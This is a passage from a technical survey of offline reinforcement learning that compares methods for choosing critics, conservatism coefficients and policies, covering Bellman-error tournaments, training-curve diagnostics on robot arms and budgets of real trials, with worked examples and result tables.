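The extra term does harm because it varies between critics. It depends on how much a critic's values differ between the possible next states, so it penalises critics that assign higher values to good outcomes than to bad ones.

In an invented example, an episode begins in a start state and moves with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 10, or a bad state, which gives a reward of 0. The episode then ends. There is only one action, and γ is 1. Half of the logged transitions leave the start state, a quarter leave the good state and a quarter leave the bad state.

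| Critic | Start | Good | Bad | Mean squared TD error | Mean squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Halfway | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The true critic has the same Bellman error as one that assigns both outcomes the same value, and both have a higher error than a critic that is wrong about each outcome by 2.5. More data would not change this ranking.

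Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, which is why it is called the double-sampling problem. At the start state, the true critic's TD error is 5 or −5. The product of two independent TD errors is 25 half the time and −25 the other half, so it averages to zero, the correct value. A log from a robot or a hospital contains no second sample, because nobody can return a patient to the same condition and observe another outcome.

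The squared TD error can rank policies badly even when transitions are deterministic and the variance term is zero. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it did poorly on deterministic pole-balancing and pendulum tasks. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, offer the explanation that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If γ is 0.99 and a critic's values are 100 too high everywhere, its Bellman error is only 1. If the errors in its values instead alternate between 1 and −1 from each state to the next, its Bellman error is 1.99, although those errors are a hundred times smaller.

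### Predicting the Bellman error with a regression

One way around the missing second sample is to train a network that predicts the average TD error from the state and action. The network can then use samples from similar states in place of repeated samples from the same state. Liu and colleagues call their version Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES). For each critic, it trains a network g on the TD errors δ and scores the critic by the average of 2gδ − g². If b is the true Bellman error, the expected score is the average of b² − (g − b)², so the worse the network predicts b, the more the score underestimates the squared Bellman error.

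This adds a network whose size and training the user has to choose. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that Bellman-error estimators of this kind replace one unsolved selection problem with another. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) answers this objection well. It trains a network to predict each critic's target instead of its TD error. Because the critic is fixed, the targets are fixed too, and the task is ordinary supervised learning. The user can hold out 20% of the episodes and keep whichever network best predicts the targets on them. Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't allow this check, because its targets change in every round.

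Liu and colleagues tested IBES on policies from conservative Q-learning with five values of α, from 0 to 1. Combining these with three learning rates, three network widths and two training lengths gave 90 candidates for each of two classic control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. They also made a random version of each task, in which an action sometimes repeats.

Every Bellman-error method reached the same regret with enough data, but IBES needed much less. Predicting the TD error probably requires a smaller network than predicting the whole target, because a good critic's errors are close to zero everywhere. Choosing the network size on held-out data also helped. In the random tasks, a network with only 32 hidden units gave poor selections no matter how large the log was.

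Whether IBES or fitted Q-evaluation did better depended on the log. When the log came from running all the candidate policies, fitted Q-evaluation had very low regret given enough episodes. When the log also included runs of a near-optimal policy, IBES did better, especially on pole balancing. IBES also often did better when there were few episodes. The most reliable approach was to shortlist ten policies by fitted Q-evaluation and take the one with the lowest Bellman error. The two methods fail in different ways. Fitted Q-evaluation sometimes greatly overrates one bad policy, but its top ten usually includes good ones.

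These logs make both methods look better than they would in practice, because they were collected by running the candidates, which an offline user can't do. Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on existing logs from two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, using half a million transitions each for training and selection. The candidates differed in α (0.5, 4 or 5) and in the number of training steps. Neither method consistently beat choosing a candidate at random.

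On Breakout, IBES tended to pick critics from early in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that none of the early candidates was close to optimal, and that barely trained critics have small values and therefore small Bellman errors. For example, if one step in a hundred gives a reward of 1, a critic that outputs zero everywhere has a mean squared Bellman error of 0.01. A useful critic with values around 10 and independent errors of about 0.5 has a mean squared Bellman error of roughly 0.5, which is fifty times as large.

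### A tournament between critics

BVFT, short for Batch Value-Function Tournament, avoids training an extra network. Zhang and Jiang turned an earlier theoretical proposal into a practical method, which scores each critic as follows:

1. Pair the critic with another candidate and round both critics' values to a grid.
2. Group the logged states and actions so that, within a group, each critic gives the same rounded value throughout.
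3. In each group, average the critic's targets, r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
4. Measure how far the critic's values are from these group averages over the whole log.
5. Repeat with every other candidate and keep the worst result as the critic's score. The critic with the lowest score wins.

Averaging the targets within a group removes the need for a second sample. In the example with the good and bad states, all visits to the start state fall into one group. The true critic's targets there average 5, which equals the value it gives that state, so its error is zero in every pairing.

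Critics are grouped in pairs because a bad critic can have zero measured error when the data is grouped by its values alone. The flat critic gives 5 everywhere, so the whole log falls into one group, where the average target is also 5. Pairing it with the true critic separates the good state from the bad one, and the flat critic is then off by 5 in both.

The grid's resolution still has to be chosen. If the grid is too fine, every transition forms its own group and the score reduces to the squared TD error, while a grid that is too coarse groups different situations together. Zhang and Jiang try several resolutions and use the one that gives the lowest score. This method did about as well as the best fixed resolution chosen in hindsight.

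Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on five Atari games, using candidates from BCQ that differed in network size, learning rate and training length. BVFT almost always did much better than the squared TD error. Picking the critic with the highest average value worked well on Pong but failed badly on Seaquest. With a million transitions, BVFT matched fitted Q-evaluation. With about a twentieth of that data, BVFT performed nearly as well as before, while fitted Q-evaluation deteriorated severely. Zhang and Jiang describe this comparison as rough, since nobody knows how to tune fitted Q-evaluation fairly.

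Liu and colleagues had less success with BVFT. In their control tasks it did about as well as the squared TD error, probably because its grid was so fine that the two measures were nearly the same. BVFT also compares every pair of candidates, so doubling the number of candidates quadruples the computation.

BVFT's guarantee assumes that one candidate is close to the optimal critic and that the behaviour policy takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. A narrow log from cautious experts violates this coverage assumption, and the choice of conservatism coefficient can matter most with such a log. Zhang and Jiang found BVFT insensitive to how often the behaviour policy acted at random in two games, but they varied this only moderately.

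### Poor critics in continuous control

Neither BVFT nor the simpler scores consistently beat a random ranking on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Zhang and Jiang found that the actor often converged long before the critic, so a good policy could have a very inaccurate critic.

BVFT-PE (for policy evaluation) replaces the maximum in the target with the policy's own action, so it tests whether a critic is correct for its own policy. A poor policy with an accurate critic passes that test, so another version also rewards high average values. Neither version helped as long as the critics came from training.

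The researchers then discarded those critics and trained new ones by fitted Q-evaluation. Selection improved greatly, but the improvement came from the re-evaluation, since ranking the policies by the new critics' average values worked equally well without any tournament.

The tournament was useful for a different task, choosing the evaluator's settings. Zhang and Jiang ran fitted Q-evaluation with several settings for each policy, used BVFT-PE to choose the most consistent critic for that policy, and ranked the policies by the chosen critics' values. This matched or beat the best single setting on all three robots. The value estimates were also more accurate than those from any fixed setting, which suggests that the best evaluator differs between policies. However, this approach needs more data, since fitted Q-evaluation used a million transitions here, compared with 50,000 for the tournament.

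### Later tournaments

Later work focuses on choosing the evaluator. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces BVFT's groups with a simpler test. The test multiplies a critic's TD error by another candidate's value for the same state and action, averages the product over the log, and takes the absolute value. The critic's score is the largest result over all candidates. Because the TD error isn't squared before averaging, the score has no variance term, and the correct critic's average is zero in expectation whichever candidate supplies the multiplier. In the example with two outcomes, the halfway critic scores 6.25 and the true critic scores 0.

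The method, LSTD-Tournament, needs no grid. It needs four times as much data to halve the error in its guarantee, while BVFT needs sixteen times as much. The guarantee assumes that the correct critic is among the candidates and that a matrix built from each pair of critics is invertible, which depends partly on the log's coverage. If two critics are nearly the same, the matrix is nearly singular and the guarantee becomes very weak. *Bellman Tournaments* notes that this may happen when comparing similar hyperparameter settings.

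Miyaguchi (2026), in *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, trains a function to expose each critic's errors instead of using the other candidates to do so. The score is the largest average product of this function and the TD error, divided by the function's size, with the divisor kept at 1 or above so that the variance stays finite. The guarantee applies to the Bellman error itself. Its bound tightens with data at the same rate as LSTD-Tournament's, but includes an additional error that depends on how well the function can be trained. The evidence so far is a proof of concept on FrozenLake, a small grid world, where the estimator stayed close to the best candidate for an expert, a medium and a random policy.

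*Bellman Tournaments* uses pairwise Bellman validation, which multiplies a critic's TD error by the difference between its values and another candidate's. The ideal multiplier would be the critic's own error (its values minus the true ones), and the difference approximates this if the other candidate is nearly right. A penalty stops very bad candidates from making a good critic look wrong. The method does not require the correct critic to be among the candidates, and near-duplicates don't weaken its guarantee.

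It assumes that the average product can't be close to zero for a critic that is far from the best candidate. This holds if the target policy produced the log, but may fail otherwise. The paper gives a sufficient condition, stricter than necessary, that γ²C is below 1, where C is the largest factor by which one step of the target policy can raise the frequency of a state and action above its frequency in the log. With γ at 0.99, C would have to be below about 1.02, which allows almost no departure from the data. Another version removes the assumption by weighting the log towards the states and actions that the target policy visits, but it requires estimating the weights.

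The paper compares the methods using 3,200 transitions for selection. The table gives the average error in the estimated value of the target policy. Hopper errors are in units of return, and errors on the benchmark by Fu and colleagues are fractions of the range between the best and worst policies.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | Fu and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
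| The same, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper, the new method's error is about a quarter of the squared TD error's with good coverage and less than half with poor coverage. On the benchmark, however, every selector's average error was above 0.5, the largest error possible for an estimate fixed at the middle of the range. The 60 candidate critics for each policy may all have been poor, in which case no selector could have done well. The benchmark candidates came from fitted Q-evaluation with neural networks, as a real user's would, whereas Liu, Zhao and colleagues generated the Hopper candidates from altered versions of the simulator.

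### Bellman tests and deliberately lowered critics

A conservative penalty is designed to make the critic violate the Bellman equation. As in the earlier one-state example, conservative Q-learning with a fixed μ moves each value away from its target by α · (μ(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1), if the critic can represent any values. This shift is the Bellman error on the log. Its mean square over the behaviour policy's actions is α² · D(s), where D(s) is the earlier measure of departure from the behaviour policy, with μ in place of the learned policy. In the example with a common and a rare action, D is 1.78, so the mean squared Bellman error is zero at α = 0, 0.018 at α = 0.1 and 0.071 at α = 0.2. A user who ranked these critics by their Bellman error on the log would always choose the one with no penalty, regardless of how good or bad the rare action was.

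The Bellman error test penalises caution about rare logged actions but may not penalise optimism about unlogged ones. In the first section's example, the critic overvalued the unlogged action "fast" at 15, and so overvalued the logged action leading to it at 14.5. The logged action's target is also 14.5, so its Bellman error is zero. The test never checks the 15 because the log has no transition for "fast". A cautious critic that lowered "fast" to 5 and gave the earlier action its correct value of 10 would also have an error of zero. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues prove more generally that, with a finite log, infinitely many wrong critics can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly.

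The severity of this problem depends on where a method applies its conservatism. TD3+BC penalises only the actor, so its critic should satisfy the Bellman equation for its own policy. ReBRAC's critic penalty and the uncertainty penalty used by Jeong and colleagues both lower the targets, so a larger coefficient should increase either critic's Bellman error. The variant of conservative Q-learning by Shimizu and colleagues penalises only actions unlike the logged ones, so its penalty should have little effect on the Bellman error measured on logged actions.

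The calculation for conservative Q-learning also ignores the possibility that a real network's values may diverge when α is zero. Divergence would produce large Bellman errors on held-out data, and the test would reject the network. In the control tasks of Liu and colleagues, where α ranged from 0 to 1, IBES still selected well when the log was wide enough. The behaviour policy there acted at random 40% of the time, so with two actions it took the less common one 20% of the time. For a uniform μ, this makes D 0.56, so even the largest α would add little to the error, but a narrow log would make D much larger.

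Zhang and Jiang also tried BVFT on Atari critics from conservative Q-learning and got results similar to those for BCQ. But the candidates differed only in network size, learning rate and training length. Because they all had the same penalty weight, the penalty probably raised their Bellman errors by similar amounts, which would leave the ranking largely unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BVFT can rank critics trained with different values of α.

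A user can avoid the clash by evaluating each policy again without the penalty before applying any Bellman test, as Zhang and Jiang do in their continuous-control experiments. LSTD-Tournament, Miyaguchi's estimator and pairwise Bellman validation all compare critics for one fixed target policy, so a user can supply critics trained by fitted Q-evaluation without the penalty. IBES, the original BVFT and the method in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* score the critics from training, so the clash can affect them.

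With five values of α and four evaluator settings, re-evaluation requires twenty runs of fitted Q-evaluation, a tournament among four critics for each policy, and a final ranking of the policies by estimated value. It also reintroduces the weaknesses of fitted Q-evaluation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that fitted Q-evaluation often diverged in their preliminary tests on policies from conservative Q-learning. Liu and colleagues reject any policy whose estimate exceeds the largest possible return by more than 100, but this catches only extreme cases of divergence.

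A better solution would be a Bellman test that is pessimistic about actions the log barely covers. Zhang and Jiang leave this as an open problem for BVFT. BVFT's groups change with every pair of critics, so a state and action may have plenty of similar data in one comparison and almost none in the next.

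## Reading training curves in robot learning

The Bellman tests score a critic after training has finished, but a user can also look at how its values and losses changed during training. In supervised learning, training curves often show that a model is too small or has trained for too long. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh, et al., 2021) develops a similar way of reading the curves for conservative Q-learning, intended to let a robotics team improve a policy before running it.

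### Three curves and four patterns

The workflow tracks three averages over the log:

- the critic's value for the logged actions;
- the squared TD error;
- the penalty term, which is the difference between the two means in the training loss, before α multiplies it.

Kumar and colleagues define overfitting as a very low training loss with a poor return, and underfitting as a high training loss with a poor return. Offline users can't see the return, so they look for patterns in the training curves instead.

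| Pattern | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The average value rises and then falls, and the penalty term is very low | Overfitting | Regularise the critic, or stop at the peak |
| The average value doesn't fall, and a larger network reduces the TD error or the penalty term | Underfitting | Keep the larger network, or regularise the critic to increase its effective capacity |
| The average value still falls after regularisation | α too large | Lower α |
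| The penalty term stays high even with a larger network | α too small | Raise α until the term ends below zero |

For overfitting, they recommend dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, or a variational information bottleneck, which limits how much the network can encode about each state. For underfitting, they use a deeper policy network (a ResNet) and DR3, a regulariser that discourages the critic from representing consecutive states too similarly.

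If a run overfits, the user deploys the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from the point where the average value peaks. If the actor learns more slowly than the critic, the next checkpoint may be better. If regularisation makes the values level off instead of falling, any checkpoint from the plateau should work.

The paper also suggests detecting underfitting from a single run by dividing the TD error by 1 − γ and comparing the result with the range of possible returns. This is less reliable than training a larger network, because the result is closer to an upper limit on the critic's error than to an estimate of it. In the previous section's example, the critic's errors alternated between 1 and −1, and its Bellman error was 1.99. With γ at 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ gives a possible error of 199.

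### Why the average value peaks

In an idealised version of the algorithm, a stronger penalty has no direct effect on the average value of the logged actions, because its changes to individual values cancel exactly when averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the average is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.444α) + 0.1 × (1.0 − 4α), which is 0.55 for every α.

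The penalty affects the average value through later states. After each update, the new average equals the mean logged reward plus γ times the mean of the highest action value in each next state. If the policy prefers a rare action in a next state, the penalty lowers that action's value, which lowers the target for the logged action before it. These reductions take many updates to spread backwards through an episode, so the average can rise for a long time before it drops. Meanwhile, the policy shifts away from rare actions and towards the behaviour policy. Stopping training at the peak therefore limits how conservative the policy becomes, even though α stays the same.

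Kumar and colleagues prove that, in this idealised version, the average can't fall while it is below the log's own discounted return. They infer that values fall only after the algorithm has found a policy better than the behaviour policy. But the critic's values can also exceed the log's return because the critic overestimates, so the researchers apply this reasoning only when the penalty term is low. Real networks can also break the theorem's assumptions. In the original experiments with conservative Q-learning, an unsuitable threshold drove the predicted values down to minus a million.

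The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the critic starts at zero. If a task gives a reward of −1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the correct value is near −100 for a long episode. The value curve of a healthy critic that starts near zero then falls for most of training. A user with such rewards would have to add a constant to them or interpret the curve differently.

### Results in simulation and on two robot arms

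In the simulated tasks, a WidowX robot arm had to use camera images to put an object in a tray or take one out of a drawer. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Kumar and colleagues trained on 50, 100, 500 and 10,000 recorded attempts. With 50 or 100 attempts, the average value rose and then fell, and the checkpoints near the peak were close to the best in each run. Adding the bottleneck to runs with 100 attempts stopped the fall and improved the policies on both tasks, roughly doubling performance on the drawer task.

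They then kept the log at 5,000 attempts and increased the number of different objects from 1 to 35. The average values didn't fall, but with 10 or more objects the TD error was between 1 and 2. By their calculation, this implied value errors of 30 to 60 on a task with a maximum return of 30. A deeper policy network and DR3 improved performance with 10, 20 and 35 objects.

The first real robot, a Sawyer arm, had to put a lid on a pot or open a drawer, with 100 human-controlled demonstrations for each task. The curves indicated underfitting, so the researchers increased the policy network from three convolutional layers to nine, and both errors fell. In 12 trials per task, successes rose from 0 to 9 for the lid and from 0 to 8 for the drawer, an overall success rate of 71%. This improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

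The second robot was a real WidowX arm, which had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. Its log held 200 attempts by a noisy scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time. The average value rose and then fell, and the workflow selected epoch 50, just after the peak. To check this choice, the researchers also tested later checkpoints, with nine trials each.

| Training | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
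|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 7/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| With the bottleneck | 3/9 | 8/9 | 7/9 | 7/9 |

The steady decline in the first row supports the checkpoint rule, although nine trials is a small sample. If two policies were equally good, the first would still lead by at least as much as 7 successes to 4 about one time in six. For 7 to 2, the chance is about 3%. The bottleneck helped mainly by making the exact stopping time matter less. According to the paper's text, all four policies trained with the bottleneck succeeded seven or eight times, but its table lists only three successes for the epoch 50 policy, perhaps because the values had not yet levelled off.

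### What the workflow does with α

These gains came from changing the network size, regularisation and stopping time, while α stayed at 1.0 in all the main experiments, on real robots and in simulation. That value came from an earlier study that had introduced the same simulated tasks, so the default was reused on tasks about as close to its source as possible. The workflow assumes that such a default gives roughly the right balance. Kumar and colleagues expect α to need tuning when the data are very diverse or come from a narrow expert policy.

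The researchers used the workflow to choose the regularisation strength offline. For a simulated task with 100 attempts, they tried four dropout rates and kept the one that stopped the average value from falling while the penalty term remained clearly negative. They chose the weight of an L2 penalty on the network's parameters in the same way. Both choices improved the policy and made its performance steadier. For an L1 penalty, none of the three weights they tried met both conditions, and none improved performance.

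The rules for α were tested only in simulation, with values from 0 to 50. The rule for raising α worked on clear failures. At α = 0, the critic's values diverged upwards. At 0.01, they were stable, but the penalty term stayed near zero even with a larger network. Both policies were poor. At 0.1 or 1.0, the penalty term fell to around −5 and the checkpoint rule could find a good policy.

The rule for lowering α has no clear stopping point. At 0.1, 2 and 10, the average value rose and then fell in the same way. Yet the policies trained with α = 10 were generally worse, and at 50 every checkpoint was poor. Kumar and colleagues justify lowering α from 10 or 50 by pointing out that runs with smaller values overfit too. By that reasoning, a user who starts at 2 should also go lower, although 2 worked well. The bottleneck improved performance at 0.1 and 2 but not at 10, which a user could confirm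 only by running the policies. In these tests, a user could rule out 0.01 from the curves but could not use them to choose between 0.1 and 2.

This reading of the curves applies only to offline methods whose penalty feeds into the critic's estimates of future value, so that the values reflect later departures from the data. The researchers adapted the overfitting rules to a version of BRAC by adding its penalty to the critic's value before averaging. With 100 recorded attempts on the simulated drawer task, BRAC's performance eventually fell to zero, but the adapted rule found a checkpoint near the best, and dropout prevented the collapse. They exclude BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC, which constrain only the current action. A user of TD3+BC therefore can't expect a peak in the critic's values to mean the same thing.

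### Selecting RAMBO's settings by the size and stability of its values

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) used values from training to choose between separate runs, including runs with different conservatism coefficients. RAMBO learns a model of the environment and trains the policy partly on simulated experience from it. It also trains the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the log, which makes the model pessimistic about situations the log doesn't cover. A larger conservatism coefficient, λ, gives this pessimism more weight. The other important setting, k, is the number of steps in each simulated run.

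The researchers compared three combinations: k = 2 with λ = 0.0003, k = 5 with λ = 0.0003, and k = 5 with λ = 0. Their offline rule scores each combination based on the size and stability of the critic's values during training, and selects the one with the lowest score. They then retrained that combination with five seeds.

Over 12 D4RL datasets for walking and running robots, the offline choices scored 785.5 in total, compared with 826.2 for the combinations that did best in the simulator, an average loss of 3.4 points per dataset on the 100-point scale. Using no pessimism, with k still chosen in the simulator, gave 694.4. The offline rule therefore achieved more than two-thirds of the gain from tuned pessimism.

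The rule was less good at identifying the best combination, which it chose on six of the 12 datasets. Choosing at random among three combinations would pick the best one on at least six datasets about 18% of the time, and always using k = 5 with λ = 0.0003 would have picked it on five. The table lists the six datasets where the rule did not choose the best combination.

| Dataset | Best in the simulator (k, λ) | Chosen offline (k, λ) | Best score | Offline score |
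|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 5, 0 | 2, 0.0003 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| Hopper, random | 2, 0.0003 | 5, 0 | 21.6 | 15.5 |
| Walker2d, random | 5, 0 | 5, 0.0003 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 5, 0.0003 | 2, 0.0003 | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 5, 0.0003 | 5, 0 | 68.9 | 67.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 5, 0.0003 | 2, 0.0003 | 93.7 | 79.3 |

The average loss on these datasets was 7.8 points. Some of it may be noise, since repeating the same combination on the other six datasets changed the score by up to 6.2 points in either direction. The rule chose the wrong combination on every HalfCheetah dataset and every random dataset. On two of these six, including the one with the largest loss, only k was wrong.

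On AntMaze, the total score fell from 67.0 with simulator tuning to 37.8 with the offline rule, out of a possible 600. Most of the loss came from the two medium mazes, where the rule chose λ = 0.0003 but λ = 0 did better. Using no pessimism on any maze would have given a total of 45.8, though the results varied too much between seeds for this difference to mean much.

The short list of candidates also made λ much easier to choose. Rigter and colleagues already knew that a λ of 0.0003 generally worked well and that zero worked on some datasets. They had also seen that a much larger λ could make training unstable and the critic's values extremely negative. They needed the rule only to choose between two plausible values, whereas a user with a new task would first have to find such values.

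### A setting calculated from the size of the log

Zhou (2023), in *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration*, derives a selection rule from a theorem instead of from training curves. The method considers all critics that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the log under many different weightings of the data, and scores each policy by the lowest value any of these critics gives it. Raising the coefficient c*, which multiplies the Bellman error, excludes more critics and makes the method less conservative. Raising λ, which penalises weightings that differ greatly from the log's own distribution, leaves fewer effective checks on the critics and makes the method more conservative.

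For critics that are linear in d features, the theorem suggests settings of the order of

n^(1/4) / (d · log(V · √n)),

where n is the number of logged transitions and V is the largest possible value. Leaving aside the logarithm, ten times as much data raises this by a factor of about 1.8. Since a larger c* is less conservative, this agrees in direction with the theorem for conservative Q-learning.

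Like that theorem, the rule leaves a constant undetermined, so a coefficient ten times larger or smaller satisfies the rule equally well. The rule could help a user adjust a working coefficient after collecting more data, but it can't supply the first value.

Zhou applied the rule in two synthetic environments, one of them a pole-balancing task, with 1,500 transitions and three levels of exploration in the data. Over 50 repetitions, the method did better than every competitor except COMBO, a model-based method that did slightly better when exploration was high. This comparison is between whole algorithms, so it doesn't measure how close the rule came to the best setting in each environment. A strong algorithm with a mediocre setting could have produced the same result.

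### Good curves and poor policies

Training curves are most useful for detecting problems that affect the training loss or make the critic's values implausible. If a network is too small, a larger one will reach a lower training loss. A diverging critic soon predicts returns above the task's maximum, which is easy to see when that maximum is 30. Comparing checkpoints within one run is also relatively safe, because they share the same logged data, reward scale and conservatism coefficient α.

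Choosing α requires comparing runs, but the penalty itself changes the values being compared. In the two-action example, the workflow's rule for raising α can select the wrong action. If μ gives each action a probability of 0.5, the penalty term equals 0.4 times the difference between the rare action's value and the common action's value. It turns negative once α exceeds 0.1125, which is also when the critic starts to prefer the common action. A user who raises α until the term is negative will therefore always end up with the common action, even if the rare one is better. The average value of the logged actions stays at 0.55 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the switch.

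Low critic values are no more informative by themselves than high ones. In Shimizu and colleagues' HalfCheetah sweep, selecting for low values would have favoured the largest penalty weight, which did badly on the medium data. In Jeong and colleagues' Hopper comparison, however, the better policy had the critic that underestimated more. Outside robotics, in Shen and colleagues' 2026 bus-holding study, the critic's final values were better for identifying failed training runs than for ranking successful ones.

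## What a few real trials add

Offline checks can rule out many bad settings, but they often can't tell the plausible ones apart. Running even a few policies gives direct evidence of their returns. The benefit depends on how many policies the user can run and which ones they try first.

### The expected best of several policies

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculate the return that a user can expect after running b policies chosen at random and keeping the best. If N trained policies have true returns V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N, the expected best is

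sum over i of V_i · ((i / N)^b − ((i − 1) / N)^b).

The term in brackets is the probability that policy i is the best of b independent draws. If three policies have returns of 20, 50 and 80, the expected best return is 50 for one draw, 63.3 for two and 70 for three. Three draws don't guarantee finding the best policy because the same policy can be drawn more than once.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this to published Hopper results from NeoRL, a benchmark meant to resemble real-world use. The table shows four of the seven methods, with the number of settings tested in brackets. PLAS limits the policy to actions that a generative model of the log can produce.

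| Method | 1 policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (3) | 1794 | 2057 | 2179 | – | – | – | – |
| Conservative Q-learning (30) | 1773 | 1954 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2603 | 2832 |
| PLAS (15) | 1475 | 1833 | 1996 | 2096 | 2316 | 2507 | – |
| BCQ (12) | 1325 | 1605 | 1742 | 1826 | 1986 | – | – |

The first few trials add the most. For conservative Q-learning, the second policy adds 181 points, while each of the last 15 adds about 15 on average. Running four policies instead of one gives more than a third of the gain from running 30.

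The ranking also depends on how many policies the user can run. Cloning is the best choice for up to three, and its three policies still slightly beat four from conservative Q-learning. A paper that reported only the final scores would miss this, because conservative Q-learning is well ahead on those. With a single trial, cloning leads by only about 1%, so the main reason to choose it is that it does no worse and has no conservatism coefficient to set.

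Behavioral cloning had only three settings in this comparison, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran their own experiments with equal search budgets for cloning, conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC. The tasks simulated stock trading, energy management and industrial control. Cloning was still competitive when the user could run only a few policies.

These results apply to choosing a whole configuration, not just a coefficient. The search included two penalty weights and four thresholds for conservative Q-learning, and five values of α for TD3+BC. It also varied learning rates and discount factors. Fujimoto and Gu had found little difference between α values of 2 and 3 in TD3+BC, so the other settings may account for much of the spread.

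Ranking the policies offline first should reduce the number of trials needed, but no ranking method worked best in every case. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared fitted Q-evaluation, the TD error and the average squared distance between a policy's actions and the logged ones. The best method depended on how many trials were allowed, and when few were allowed, picking policies at random was sometimes as good as any of them. The distance measure did reasonably well on the energy and industrial tasks, but it is unsuitable for tuning a conservatism coefficient because it would nearly always rank the strictest setting first.

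### Choosing which policy to run next

A user can also decide on each trial in light of the earlier ones. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from related ones:

1. Estimate every policy's return from the log by fitted Q-evaluation.
2. Compare the policies' actions in 1,000 logged states. If two policies' actions differ by d on average, assume that the correlation between their returns is exp(−d / ℓ), where the model fits ℓ to the results.
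3. Combine the estimates and any trial results into a mean and a standard deviation for each policy.
4. Run the policy with the highest mean plus five standard deviations for one episode.
5. Update the model and repeat. When the budget runs out, recommend the policy with the highest mean.

Suppose the offline estimate for a policy is 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and four episodes average 40, with a per-episode standard deviation of 20. The four-episode average then also has a standard deviation of 10, so if we ignore the other policies, it gets the same weight as the offline estimate and the combined mean is 50.

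The result of a trial also changes the predictions for policies that act similarly. This should be useful when sweeping a conservatism coefficient, since neighbouring values tend to produce similar policies. A bad run at one loose setting would then lower the predictions for nearby settings.

The researchers tested the method on nine standard control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. They measured the recommended policy's regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The method soon had lower regret than either fitted Q-evaluation alone or trials spread evenly over the candidates. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret fell to less than half that of fitted Q-evaluation in fewer than 100 episodes.

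Evenly spread trials did worse than fitted Q-evaluation alone at every budget tested. One likely reason is that 100 episodes give 200 candidates an average of only half an episode each. In some control tasks, one policy's return also varied more between episodes than true returns varied between policies. On the robot-arm tasks, which had only 25 candidates, evenly spread trials came close to the active method after 100 episodes. A user who has narrowed the choice to a few coefficients may therefore gain little from scheduling trials in a more sophisticated way.

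Konyushkova and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that stacks objects, using 20 policies at a time from a set of 36. Fitted Q-evaluation already ranked these policies very well, but the active method achieved lower regret within 200 evaluations. Each evaluation involved one attempt with each of five groups of objects, so 200 evaluations could mean close to 1,000 attempts. They then used the results to predict the best of 69 checkpoints from one training run. The five they tested beat the previous best policy by 1.6% to 5.0%.

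The method assumes that the offline estimates are equally reliable for every policy, but fitted Q-evaluation tends to overrate loosely constrained ones. Adding five standard deviations also favours policies for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Early trials may therefore test the loosest settings, which are the most likely to fail badly.

### One budget for choosing and fine-tuning

The user can also fine-tune a policy on the data from real trials. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, divide one budget of trials between choosing a policy and fine-tuning it. They trained 16 candidates on each of 16 datasets from four simulated walking and running robots, using four algorithms (including implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC), two batch sizes and two learning rates.

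Each round of the method uses 10,000 transitions to fine-tune one policy and another 10,000 to evaluate it. A time-series model then forecasts how far that policy could improve with the remaining budget. The next round uses the policy with the highest optimistic forecast, defined as the 95th percentile of 100 simulated futures. Offline estimates determine only the order in which the method first tries the policies.

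In the table, 0 is the value of a random policy, and 100 is the best value any candidate could have reached by fine-tuning within the budget. The larger budget raises that maximum, so scores in the two columns are not directly comparable.

| How the user chooses | 160,000 transitions | 320,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Highest offline estimate, then fine-tuning | 36.7 | 55.0 |
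| Equal trials for all, no fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Adaptive choice and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |
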